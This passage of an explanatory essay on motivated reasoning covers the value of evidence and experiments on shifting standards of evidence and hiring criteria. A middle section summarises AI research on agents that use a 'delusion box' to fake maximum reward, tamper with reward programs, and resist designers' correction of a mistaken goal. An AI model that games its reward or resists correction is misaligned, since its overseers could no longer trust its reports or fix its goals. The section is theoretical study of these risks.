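A person who can't expect the evidence to help may look for arguments instead. In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Various signs suggest which one. For instance, boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B outbids the other. At the bottom of a sheet of paper, the arguer writes that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with the signs that favour B and leaves out those that favour A.

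If the diamond had been in box A and the same owner had bid the same amount, the sheet would have ended with the same line. The line was equally likely either way, so reading it should not change a Bayesian's prior. Yudkowsky contrasts the arguer with a curious inquirer who lists all the signs on both boxes before writing down an 85 per cent probability for B. The inquirer would have written a different number if the signs had been different, so the number is evidence about the diamond. The arguer's conclusion could also be evidence if the bids depended on the contents, for example because owners with a better case were keener to hire help.

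Yudkowsky applies this to a driver whose brakes squeal and who doesn't want to pay for new ones. The driver looks for reasons the car might not need fixing, but the rule "Never repair anything expensive" determines his conclusion. Suppose the brakes are as likely to be sound as worn, and the driver would find a plausible excuse 95 per cent of the time if they were sound and 90 per cent of the time if they were worn. After finding one, he should be 51 per cent confident that they are sound, up from 50 per cent. Dana met Schwitzgebel and Ellis's Test A because she would have found other excuses if these had failed, so she too learns almost nothing from having found some.

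The facts in a one-sided argument may still be informative. A blue stamp on box B favours B whoever points it out, though a listener should allow for whatever the arguer left out. One commenter on the essay noted that a machine-verifiable proof avoids this problem, because its validity doesn't depend on why anyone wrote it. Yudkowsky intends the point as a caution about readers' own thinking, and warns them not to use it to dismiss their opponents. An ideal agent that knew its conclusion had driven its search for reasons would discount those reasons accordingly.

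### When free evidence is worth having

A rational agent would seldom gain by avoiding thoughts of its tax return, as the woman watching television did in the earlier example. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent maximizing expected utility always does at least as well, on average, by looking at free evidence before it decides. Frank Ramsey had reached a similar result in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

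Ahmed and Salow illustrate the theorem with an even-money, one-dollar bet on a horse called Red Rum. The agent gives the horse a 40 per cent chance of winning. Betting would lose 20 cents on average, so the agent declines. A tipster then offers a free forecast, and the agent thinks he is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss. The agent would raise its estimate of the horse's chance to 70 per cent if he forecast a win, and lower it to 10 per cent if he forecast a loss. If it listens, it will bet only when he forecasts a win, and will then gain 40 cents on average. Since that happens half the time, listening is worth 20 cents on average.

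A worse tipster might move the horse's chance only to 45 or 35 per cent. The agent would decline the bet whatever he said, and listening would be worth nothing. It couldn't be worth less than nothing, because the agent can always do after listening what it would have done anyway. Good's proof is a general version of this thought. With *e* for each possible finding and *a* for each available act,

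Σₑ *P*(*e*) × maxₐ *EU*(*a* given *e*) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ *P*(*e*) × *EU*(*a* given *e*)

The left side is the value of choosing the best act for each finding separately, and the right side is the value of choosing one act for all of them. The tip may still turn out to be wrong, because the theorem concerns only what the agent should expect beforehand.

The evidence must be free in every sense, including time, and gathering it must not change what any of the acts would bring about. The agent must also be certain that it will update correctly and then choose the best act. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that an agent without this certainty can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information. If the student suspects that she will ignore any critic who read her chapter on a train, she has some reason to doubt that more readers would help her.

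The unmarked clock is a problem here too. Ahmed and Salow suppose that a bet on "odd" costs 60 cents and pays a dollar. After looking at the clock, the person will always be at least 67 per cent confident that the number is odd, so she will always buy the bet. But before looking, she knows that the bet has only a 50 per cent chance of winning, so she knows that looking will cost her 10 cents on average.

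Their other counterexample is an agent that dislikes risk in a way expected utility theory forbids. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. If the outcomes are settled by drawing one of 100 tickets, the options in each pair differ only on the same 11 tickets. Once such a person learns that the drawn ticket is among those 11, the two choices become identical, and she can't keep both preferences. So in at least one of the choices, she would rather not find out whether the ticket is among them. Ahmed and Salow claim only that these preferences aren't obviously irrational.

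Good's theorem can also fail if the agent cares about its own beliefs. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She could first read a summary that names the villain, but she sensibly refuses because knowing the villain would spoil the novel.

However, caring about a belief doesn't always give an agent a reason to avoid evidence. In one of Salow's examples, a person wants to believe that her colleagues like her, whether or not they do. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure that they do. If her comfort is proportional to her confidence, finding out doesn't change her expected comfort, because her expected confidence is still 80 per cent. But if she gets 10 units of comfort whenever she is more than half sure, and none otherwise, finding out would reduce her expected comfort from 10 to 8. She should then ask only if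 the answer is worth more than 2 units to her in other ways. If she doesn't ask, she avoids a test but doesn't loosen her standards, because she still believes only what her evidence supports.

Evidence can also leave an agent worse off because of what other people know about her. In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist works out which of two boxes a person would pick if nothing favoured either, and puts a dollar in that box. Someone who saw where the dollar went then offers her a note naming the box, and she thinks the note is 90 per cent likely to be right. If she reads it, she will follow it and can expect 90 cents, whereas she can expect the whole dollar if she leaves it unread. Schwarz's reasoning assumes causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about. In a more everyday case, a person selling an old car may do better not to have it inspected if buyers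 would find out about the inspection and assume the worst when she didn't mention the result.

### Wanting the signal

Good's theorem takes the agent's goal as given, and some goals make it rational to fake success. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers ideal agents with access to a "delusion box". The box sits between the agent and the rest of its environment, and the agent can program it to replace the agent's observations with anything it likes. The agents are based on AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner that no real computer could run.

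Ring and Orseau argue that a reinforcement-learning agent, whose utility is the reward it observes, will program the box to show it the maximum reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent expects an average of *r* without the box, it will start using the box by the time its probability that the box exists passes 1 / (2 − *r*). For an agent that expects 0.5, that is 67 per cent. A goal-seeking agent whose goal is defined by its observations will use the box to show itself the observations that count as success, if that is quicker than achieving them without it. An agent that wants to predict its inputs correctly will use the box to make them easy to predict.

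Only an agent that seeks knowledge has reason to leave the box alone most of the time, because it learns nothing about the rest of the environment from a signal it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau call these claims "statements" backed by "arguments", since not all of them have rigorous proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent applies to a version that already knows its environment.

These agents aren't making a mistake. The reinforcement-learning agent can set its reward to the maximum and still receive accurate information about everything else, so it may know that it has done no work. Salamon attributed similar behaviour in people partly to their failure to look beyond the nearest small reward. But an ideal agent can look as far ahead as it likes and still choose the box, because it only ever wanted the signal.

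An agent with a goal about the world has no such reason. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes defining utility over the agent's model of its environment instead of its raw observations. A cleaning robot built this way could cover its sensor and see a spotless room, but its model would still contain the dirt, so covering the sensor would gain it nothing. This works only if the model is accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* describes a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. It calls such errors serious failures, but much simpler ones than wireheading.

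### Changing the goal

Lowering a pass mark from 80 to 60 changes an agent's goal, whereas the delusion box changes only what the agent observes. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models goal changes by letting an agent choose, along with each action, the utility function it will have at the next step. In the paper's example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves and receives rewards for legal moves and for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value.

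Everitt and colleagues show that the agent's response depends on how it evaluates the future. A hedonistic agent evaluates each future situation by the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that changing its goal would not affect its later choices. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function but foresees that a changed goal will change what it does.

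Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent cares only about winning. It will win 60 per cent of its games if it keeps its goal, but only 5 per cent if it stops caring which moves it makes. The three kinds of agent would value the options as follows.

| Agent | Keep the goal | Change the goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.60 | 1.00 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 0.60 | 0.60 | Indifferent, so may change it by accident |
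| Realistic | 0.60 | 0.05 | Keeps it |

A hedonistic student would lower her pass mark at once, because by Friday she would judge the draft by the new mark and be satisfied. An ignorant student would judge the draft by the old mark but wouldn't realize that lowering the mark would stop her revising, so she would see no harm in it. A realistic student would see that lowering the mark would leave her with a draft worth 60, which fails by her current standard. She would keep the standard because it helps her get the draft worth 80 that she wants, so she doesn't need any special attachment to the standard itself.

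The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would preserve their goals for this reason, and Hibbard had proved that an ideal agent has at least one best policy that never changes its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove the stronger result that, whichever best policy a realistic agent starts with, any changes it makes to itself will leave its later actions just as good, judged by its original goal.

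An agent that judges the future by its present goal may still tamper with its evidence. Everitt and colleagues note that the chess agent might leave its utility function alone and alter the chess program so that it pays out rewards without a win. If the agent's goal is to receive rewards, a realistic agent will protect that goal and may use the delusion box to get them. An agent has reason to leave both its success criterion and its evidence intact only if its goal is about the world and it judges the future by that present goal.

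The proof also assumes that the agent knows which actions would change its goal and what would follow, and that its environment can't respond to the change itself, so nobody can read the agent's goal and reward it for adopting another. If an opponent offered to lose every game to an agent that stopped caring about chess, a realistic agent might well accept in order to win. The theorem holds whether or not the original goal is good. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistaken goal.

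Perfect optimization matters most in preventing harmful self-modification. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) study agents that sometimes choose an option slightly worse than the best. Such an agent may accept a change of goal that looks almost harmless because most of the damage lies in the future, which it discounts. Suppose each step is worth at most 1 and the agent values each later step at 90 per cent of the one before, so the total from any point on is at most 10. If its choices can fall short of the best by 0.01, the loss it risks by modifying itself grows with time. After 67 steps, it could in the worst case lose all 10. An agent that optimizes perfectly but has its goal wrong by 0.01 at each step loses at most 0.2, however long it runs.

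## What have experiments shown about people shifting their standards?

People who reach the conclusion they wanted may have loosened a standard, looked for different evidence, or weighed the evidence differently. To tell these apart, an experiment has to measure the standard itself. Psychologists have measured evidential thresholds by letting people decide when they have seen enough evidence, and success criteria by asking how much each qualification matters for a job or a college place. In the threshold experiments, people consistently tested unwelcome claims more strictly than welcome ones. The best-known experiment on criteria, about hiring a police chief, gave a different result when researchers repeated it with more than forty times as many people.

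### How much evidence is enough

In 1992, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published three experiments on how much evidence people need before reaching a conclusion. In the first, participants judged which of two students was more intelligent, believing they would later work closely with the one they chose. One student was unpleasant, so participants had a reason to hope he was the less intelligent of the two. They needed less information to decide that he was the less intelligent student than to decide that he was the more intelligent one.

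The point at which people stop asking for information reveals their threshold. Suppose a participant starts out undecided between two students, and each new fact is twice as likely if one particular student is the more intelligent as if the other is. Her confidence that this student is the more intelligent would rise to 67 per cent after one fact, 80 per cent after two and 89 per cent after three. If she stops after one fact when she likes the conclusion, her threshold for it is at most 67 per cent. If she continues to the third fact when she dislikes the conclusion, her threshold for it is above 80 per cent.

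The other two experiments used a fake medical test. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert described the set-up in a newspaper article, which Decision Science News quotes in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Ditto and Lopez said they were testing participants for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see if it turned green. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so the result was good news for the first group and bad news for the second.

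Participants who got bad news took longer to decide that the test was complete. They were also more likely to test themselves again, rated the test as less accurate, and listed more recent irregularities in their lives that might have affected the result. Each extra second without a colour change was more evidence that the strip wouldn't change, so the longer wait shows that they wanted more evidence before accepting the result.

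Ordinary caution doesn't explain this. People who worried mainly about missing an illness would be slower to accept good news, because a false all-clear could leave the illness untreated, but participants were slower to accept bad news. Their prior beliefs may justify this better, since most people have good reason to think they are healthy and should find a bad result more surprising. Psychologists still dispute how far prior beliefs, rather than wishes, explain findings of this kind.

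The saliva experiment also can't show which threshold moved. It compared bad news with good news, so participants might have raised their threshold for bad news, lowered it for good news, or done both.

### "Can I believe this?" and "Must I believe this?"

Thomas Gilovich, a psychologist at Cornell University, proposed in 1991 that when people like a claim, they ask in effect, "Can I believe this?" They can usually answer yes, because some evidence supports almost any claim. When they dislike a claim, they ask, "Must I believe this?" and can often answer no, because almost all evidence has some flaw.

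The student with the thesis chapter asked the first question when she reread her own introduction and the second when she dismissed the friend who had read the chapter on a train.

A strict standard and a loose one can both be reasonable. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan point out in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002) that American courts use a strict standard in criminal trials and a looser one in civil trials. O. J. Simpson won his criminal trial and lost the civil one, although much of the evidence was the same. But the type of trial determines which standard a jury must apply. A juror who chose the standard after deciding which verdict she wanted would be shifting standards in the way Gilovich describes.

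According to Dawson and colleagues, people will even openly choose the standard that favors the conclusion they want. In then-unpublished studies, they asked participants which standard of evidence was appropriate for settling a factual question. Participants who wanted to reject the claim endorsed a version of "Must I believe this?", and those who wanted to accept it endorsed a version of "Can I believe this?"

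Their published experiments tested the idea less directly, with a logic puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards on a table show E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that any card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The solver must turn over only the cards needed to find out whether the rule is true.

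The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 is useless, because the rule doesn't say that only vowels have even numbers behind them. Usually only about 20 per cent of people get this right. Most turn over the E but overlook the 7, and many add the 4, which could fit the rule but couldn't refute it. Offering them money doesn't help much, so wanting to be right apparently isn't enough to make people look for the card that could prove the rule wrong.

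Dawson and colleagues predicted that wanting a hypothesis to be false would help people test it. In their first study, 44 Cornell students filled in a questionnaire about how strong and changeable their emotions were. Half scored high and half scored low. The experimenter then described a supposed study of monks and rabbis. Some students were asked to test the hypothesis that everyone in it with a high score had died early, and others the same hypothesis about low scores. To test it, students chose two of four cards, which read "low", "high", "early death" and "late death".

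Of the 24 students whose own type supposedly died early, 46 per cent chose the right cards, compared with 10 per cent of the 20 who were testing the hypothesis about the other type. Someone picking two cards at random would be right one time in six. Nearly everyone chose the card for the type named in the hypothesis, so the groups differed mainly in whether they also chose "late death", the card that could show someone of that type living to an old age.

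The Cornell study's design rules out some simpler explanations. In an earlier study by another researcher, people had tested rules such as "If one buys a K-make car, one is always dissatisfied". They did better when the outcome was bad, but the card they needed then read "satisfied buyer", which people tended to choose whatever the rule. In the Cornell study, everybody needed the "late death" card. The rule about high scores was also bad news for some students and harmless to others, so its wording couldn't explain the difference in their results.

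In the second study, eighty students tested rules based on stereotypes, such as "All Asian Americans are smart" or "All women are bad drivers", which participants had suggested. The students could choose as many cards as they liked.

| Rule | Students | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, about the student's own group | 31 | 52% |
| Negative, about another group | 25 | 16% |
| Positive, about the student's own group | 14 | 14% |
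| Positive, about another group | 10 | 20% |

Students did no better on flattering rules about their own groups than on those about other groups, even though familiarity with one's own group should make it easier to think of exceptions to flattering rules as well as unflattering ones. For example, a woman probably knows more good women drivers than a man does, or at least thinks of them sooner, which would help her find exceptions to a rule that women drive badly.

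In both studies the stricter test was the correct one. Students who disliked a rule reasoned well about it, though perhaps for a poor reason, while the rest used too lenient a test. Students who had a reason to welcome a rule did about as badly as those with no stake in it. This suggests, as the saliva experiment couldn't, that dislike raised the standard and liking did little to lower it. The comparison is weak, however, because it involves very few people and because scores of 16 or 20 per cent leave little room to do worse.

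All the samples were small. The first study had 44 students, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 60 percentage points. Dawson and colleagues don't think the successful students had become better at logic in general, since a student thinking "this can't be right" may find the right card without understanding why it is right. They also report that people who dislike a claim usually accept it in the end if the evidence is solid, so this kind of raised threshold delays an unwelcome belief but doesn't rule it out.

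### Choosing a police chief

Shifting success criteria are easier to observe, because people can rate how much each qualification matters. In 2005 the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen published three experiments that asked people for such ratings, to learn how someone could prefer a man for a traditionally male job and still believe he had won it on merit.

Uhlmann and Cohen proposed that people see both applicants accurately, then decide that the job calls for whatever qualifications the man has. This would be standard shifting in the sense used here, because the criterion would depend on who met it. Another possibility is that people misjudge the applicants, seeing the man as tougher or more capable than a woman with the same record.

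In Experiment 1, 73 students evaluated one applicant for police chief. The applicant was either a man or a woman, and either streetwise or educated. The streetwise applicant had worked for years as an officer in the town, served on the homicide squad and made many arrests, but had little formal education and was bad at dealing with the media. The educated applicant had degrees, political connections and long experience as an administrator, but had spent little time on the street and was rather reserved. Either set of strengths could plausibly suit a police chief, so a student who wanted to hire or reject the applicant could give a respectable argument for doing so.

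The students rated the applicant on each characteristic and then rated how important each one was for the job. The applicant's gender affected the importance ratings but not the ratings of the applicant. When the male applicant was educated, students gave education an average importance of 8.27, but when he was streetwise they gave it 7.07. The students therefore adjusted the criterion to suit the male applicant, but did not do the same for the female applicant.

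Uhlmann and Cohen also measured how closely each person's criteria fitted the applicant, by checking whether people gave more importance to the traits they thought the applicant had. For example, someone might rate an applicant as educated but not tough, then rate education as essential and toughness as unimportant. People whose criteria favoured the male applicant in this way tended to consider themselves more objective, agreeing more strongly with statements such as "My decision-making in this study was rational and objective".

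This fits Kunda's "illusion of objectivity". A person who has adjusted the job criteria to suit an applicant can check him against them, find that he meets them, and sincerely report having followed a rule. Another possible explanation is that people who already feel objective trust their prejudices more readily. Uhlmann and Cohen (2007) later found support for this second explanation when reminding people of their own objectivity made them rely more on sexist beliefs and stereotypes.

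In Experiment 2, the job was professor of women's studies instead of police chief, and this time participants shifted their criteria in favour of the woman. This suggests they were fitting the criteria to whichever applicant they expected or wanted to see in the job.

Experiment 3 tested whether the shift caused the discrimination. Its 117 participants again considered applicants for police chief, but some had to commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender. Only those who chose their criteria afterwards discriminated against the woman. This suggests that participants needed flexible criteria to act on a preference for a man. If they had used the criteria only to justify that preference afterwards, those who committed early could still have rated him higher. Another possibility is that stating criteria in advance reminded people to be fair, in which case the criteria themselves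 may have mattered less.

Other researchers had also found that people shifted their standards to favour the candidate they wanted to choose. Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) had people choose between a man and a woman for a job at a construction company, where one had more education and the other more experience. Participants tended to pick the man and to attach more importance to whichever qualification he had more of. In the same series of experiments, people choosing between a white and a black college applicant tended to favour the black one and inflated the importance of that applicant's strengths.

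Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner (2002) had white students assess college applicants whose records were strong throughout, weak throughout or mixed. More prejudiced students discriminated against black applicants mainly when the record was mixed, and they weighted its conflicting parts in ways that fitted their decisions. This shows a limit to how far people can shift their standards, because a uniformly strong record left the students no weakness to emphasize.

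### The hiring experiment repeated

Fifteen years later, Uhlmann joined Tierney, Hardy and colleagues to test his own findings. *Creative destruction in science* (2020) combined materials from the 2005 and 2007 papers in a new experiment with 3,251 American adults. The team registered their predictions and analyses in advance, so they couldn't easily choose a favourable analysis after seeing the data.

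Experiment 1 in 2005 divided 73 students among four versions, or about 18 to each, while the new experiment had about 800 people in each group. If ratings within a version typically differ from their average by 2 points, chance alone will commonly produce a gap of around 0.7 points between two groups of 18, but only around 0.1 points between two groups of 800. A difference as large as the original 1.2 points would therefore have been very hard to miss in the new experiment.

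Tierney and colleagues found that the applicant's gender had no overall effect on the hiring criteria or on how people perceived the applicant's characteristics. The results therefore supported neither the idea that people shift their criteria nor the rival explanation, that people misjudge women's abilities because of stereotypes.

People who considered themselves highly objective did shift their criteria, but in favour of the female applicant, reversing the earlier link with objectivity. Reminding men of their own objectivity also led them to rate her more favourably, whereas in the 2007 paper such reminders had increased discrimination against women.

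The hiring decisions had changed too. Men rated the female applicant slightly higher than the male one, by about an eighth of a standard deviation. The evidence for this preference was borderline in the whole sample and weaker after the researchers excluded people who had failed attention checks or otherwise given poor data. Women showed no preference in the whole sample and a slight one for the male applicant after the exclusions. Of 194 scientists who tried to predict the results, 184 thought men would favour the male applicant.

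Tierney and colleagues consider two explanations for the men's behaviour. Participants may have recognized the study's purpose and tried not to look sexist. People who had taken part in a similar study before tended to favour the woman, which supports this explanation. Alternatively, participants may have sincerely wanted a woman to get the job, and those who firmly rejected sexist beliefs did tend to favour her. Tierney and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, partly because the preference for the woman appeared among men, who more often report a fear of seeming sexist.

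The result about objectivity fits the second explanation better. If people were only managing how they looked to the researchers, those who felt most objective would have no obvious reason to adjust their criteria most. People may still fit criteria to the applicant they favour, and many may now favour the woman. But this theory also predicted that criteria would shift towards women overall, and they didn't.

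One result did support the original account of discrimination. Some men wrote about a time when they had failed to live up to their most important value, and others about a time when they had succeeded. Those who wrote about failing were less favourable to the female applicant, as one would expect if wounded pride brought out a motive to favour men, but even they didn't rate the male applicant above her.

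The new experiment differed from the original. Before reading about the applicant, every participant unscrambled sentences, some containing words such as "pink" and "Barbie", and then answered questions or wrote a short essay. The participants were also older than typical students, and 71 per cent of them were women. More importantly, Tierney and colleagues didn't repeat the condition from Experiment 3 in which people fixed their criteria first. The new experiment found no overall discrimination against women, so that condition would have had little to remove.

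A later experiment by Barron and colleagues (2025) is relevant to the suggestion that people hide their preferences. They designed a hiring task in which a dislike of working with women couldn't explain the choices, so any discrimination had to come from beliefs about ability. Some participants discriminated against women even when the choice clearly revealed this belief. Others discriminated only when the circumstances obscured their motive.

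We would expect this second group if people need a respectable reason before acting on a preference. It also shows how an experiment could miss discrimination by making its purpose too obvious. However, Barron and colleagues drew their conclusions from whom people hired, and a person could knowingly exploit an ambiguous choice. The study is therefore better evidence that people use flexible criteria as cover than that they deceive themselves about those criteria.

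### Parents judging research on day care

The same 2020 paper tested a finding about how people judge scientific evidence. In 2011, Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross studied people who believed that home care was better for children than day care but planned to use day care for their own. These people therefore believed the opposite of what they hoped to hear.

The participants read about two supposed studies with opposite results. One had randomly assigned children to home care or day care, and the other had used statistical matching, which compares children who are alike in other respects. Participants who felt conflicted about day care preferred whichever method had found that it did no harm. They had apparently adjusted their standard for good research to fit the answer they hoped for.

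Tierney and colleagues looked for this effect in data that Charles Ebersole, one of their co-authors, had already collected from 1,514 adults. They wrote and registered their plan after the data existed, which gives somewhat less protection than registering beforehand. Only some participants had the necessary conflict between belief and hope, but the researchers describe the sample as much larger than the original.

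The original pattern reversed, and people with conflicting beliefs and hopes favoured the method whose result matched their existing beliefs, even though that result was bad news for them. People who already had children showed the same tendency as those who only intended to have them. That is surprising if the tendency comes from a need to justify one's choices, because parents who have already used day care have more to justify.

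In an experiment by Ebersole, participants' standards for research depended on the results. Those who learned the results of two studies straight away tended to reject the method of the study that contradicted their beliefs and approve of the method of the one that agreed with them. Other participants were asked which method was more valid before they knew what either study had found. Their prior beliefs did not have this influence on the conclusions they drew.

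### Which findings stand

The findings about evidential thresholds have held up better than those about criteria, but partly because none of the work covered here tested them on the same scale. Ditto and Lopez used quite different tasks from Dawson and colleagues and got compatible results, so a quirk of one procedure is less likely to explain them. But the samples were small, and Uhlmann and Cohen's results also looked consistent across several experiments before the larger test. I am fairly confident that people examine unwelcome claims more strictly, and much less confident about the size of the difference.

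 It seems safer to rely on the direction of the effect than on figures such as 46 against 10 per cent.

The evidence no longer supports the claim that American adults in general redefine a police chief's job to suit a man when they evaluate applicants. Attitudes may have changed since 2005, or the original result may have come from small samples, and the replication can't show which. The broader claim that people adjust criteria to suit a favoured applicant has some support from the results for participants who rated themselves as highly objective, and from older experiments by Norton and colleagues and by Hodson and colleagues, which the replication didn't test.

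Committing to a standard in advance has worked in two settings, hiring and the day-care studies. The hiring result is based on 117 people and still needs a direct replication. The day-care result comes from a much larger sample, in which commitment removed the influence of people's prior beliefs. But their hopes had shown no influence even without commitment, so the result couldn't show whether commitment also reduces the influence of hopes.

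## Is the shift caused by wishes or by prior beliefs?

People in the saliva experiment may have doubted bad news because it surprised them rather than because they disliked it. The same objection applies to much of the research on motivated reasoning. Someone who finds a claim improbable should require stronger evidence for it, and people often want their existing beliefs to be true. Later experiments that better separate wishes from prior beliefs suggest that wishes have a modest effect of their own, though apparently not for every kind of wish.

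### How a reader without a wish can look biased

Suppose Ann and Ben read a study that concludes a certain claim is false. Both think the study is equally likely to be reliable, in which case its conclusion is always right, or worthless, in which case its conclusion is no better than a coin toss. Before reading it, Ann thought the claim was 90 per cent likely to be true, and Ben thought it was 10 per cent likely. Neither cares whether the claim is true.

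From Ann's point of view, a reliable study had only a 10 per cent chance of reaching this conclusion, while a coin toss had a 50 per cent chance. Bayes' theorem gives her a new probability that the study is reliable:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 17 per cent

Ben thought a reliable study had a 90 per cent chance of reaching the same conclusion, so his figure is much higher:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 64 per cent

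If a psychologist asked Ann and Ben to rate the study, Ben would rate it highly and Ann wouldn't. If Ann also happened to hope that the claim was true, the psychologist might easily attribute her rating to that hope.

Ann should still become less confident in the claim. The study had a 75 per cent chance of reaching its conclusion if the claim is false and a 25 per cent chance if it is true, so both readers treat that conclusion as three-to-one evidence against the claim, even though they disagree about the study's quality. Ann's probability falls from 90 to 75 per cent, and Ben's from 10 to 4 per cent.

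Prior beliefs can also cause errors without any wish. Ann would make a mistake if she used her opinion of the claim twice, first to cut the study's reliability to 17 per cent and then to decide how much such an unreliable study should change her confidence in the claim. She would end up 87 per cent confident instead of 75. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever fits one's existing beliefs. Before attributing the shift to a wish, a researcher has to rule out both this mistake and Ann's sound reasoning.

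### Where the usual designs fall short

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticize two standard designs. In "outcome switching", researchers describe a study's methods the same way to everyone but tell some people that it reached a politically welcome conclusion and others an unwelcome one. In "party cues", everyone gets the same information, but researchers vary which side endorses it.

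Random assignment normally lets researchers attribute a difference between groups to whatever they changed, but switching a conclusion from welcome to unwelcome usually also makes it less plausible to the reader. Likewise, an endorsement from one's own party may be evidence for someone who thinks that party is usually right. Either design could therefore produce a difference between people who, like Ann and Ben, have no wish about the conclusion.

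Researchers can try to separate wishes from prior beliefs by studying people whose hopes and beliefs conflict. In the larger sample of the day-care experiments, such people favoured the method whose result matched their beliefs rather than their hopes. Tappin found the opposite in a study of polls about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, which included people who wanted one candidate to win but expected the other to. PsyPost reports that people changed their beliefs most when a poll favoured the candidate they wanted, and that they showed little confirmation bias. None of these experiments controlled what people hoped for, so people with different hopes may also have differed in other ways.

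Even measuring people's priors doesn't always show whether a wish has shaped their beliefs. According to *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, under one natural way of modelling wishes, anyone with a wish will hold the same beliefs after any evidence as a possible person with no wish and a different prior. Suppose the facts known to one voter make a claim 50 per cent likely, but a wish triples the odds, so she reports 75 per cent. New evidence then doubles the odds, and she reports 86 per cent. Another voter has no wish, but earlier evidence has made her 75 per cent sure, and the new evidence also takes her to 86 per cent. Comparing their answers before and after the new evidence can't reveal which of them has the wish.

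### Do better reasoners rationalize more?

If people use their reasoning skills to defend favoured conclusions, the most skilled may be the most biased. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues tested this idea, known as motivated numeracy, in a study published in 2017. They showed people a table of results for a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. So 75 per cent of the cream's users improved, compared with 84 per cent of the others, but the cream looks effective because 223 is by far the largest number in the table.

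Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a handgun ban on crime. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem, but on the handgun problem their answers divided more sharply along party lines than those of people who were bad with numbers. Kahan argues that numerate people accept their first impression when it suits them and do the harder calculation when it doesn't. Similarly, students in the card experiments looked for the decisive card mainly when they disliked the rule.

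*Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) describes a related experiment that Kahan published in 2013. Participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people override intuitive but wrong answers, but Kahan told them it measured open-mindedness. He then told some that people who accept climate change tend to score higher, and others that sceptics do. People on the left rated the test as more valid when told that accepters score higher, and people on the right when told that sceptics do. The gap between left and right was largest among those who had scored highest on the test.

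Several later studies with similar designs also found that skill widened the disagreement, although one by Lind and colleagues in 2018 did not. But Tappin and colleagues point out that political identity often correlates with what people have already heard and believe about the issue. Repeating the same kind of experiment doesn't separate the two. Skilled reasoners may disagree more simply because they pay more attention to whether new evidence fits what they know.

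A person can also rate evidence harshly without rejecting it. In a 1987 experiment by Kunda, which Tappin and colleagues also describe, women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical than other participants of research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. Yet they substantially raised their estimates of their own risk.

Tappin and colleagues therefore measured beliefs instead of ratings. In their first study, 501 Americans estimated the probability that each of 16 political statements was true. One false statement was that only 10 cents of every dollar from the Clinton Foundation went to charitable causes. After each answer, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew had a two in three chance of being right. They later judged all the statements again. Someone who had given a statement a 60 per cent chance of being true and then saw TRUE should have moved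 to 75 per cent.

People with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test ended up closer to the correct figures. They moved more than low scorers on politically welcome signals and less on unwelcome ones, but mostly because low scorers had moved too far on unwelcome signals and not far enough on welcome ones, as if biased against their own side. The study gives little support to the idea that better reasoners are more biased. Skill might still magnify bias when the evidence is more complicated, because a single word gives a clever person less to argue with than a table or research report does.

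Kahan answers the objection about priors differently. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* contrasts ordinary confirmation bias, in which people's prior beliefs determine how they weigh new evidence, with a "spurious" confirmation bias, in which their political outlook determines both their prior beliefs and how they weigh the evidence. If this is right, adjusting for prior beliefs may also remove part of the effect of political loyalty. A correlation between loyalty and beliefs isn't enough to show that Kahan is right, since either could have produced the other.

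### Evidence that should change nothing

If Ann had thought the claim exactly 50 per cent likely to be true, the study's conclusion would have given her no information about the study's reliability, because a reliable study and a coin toss would have been equally likely to reach it. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, used this fact to design an experiment in which an unbiased person should learn nothing about a message's source, whatever her politics.

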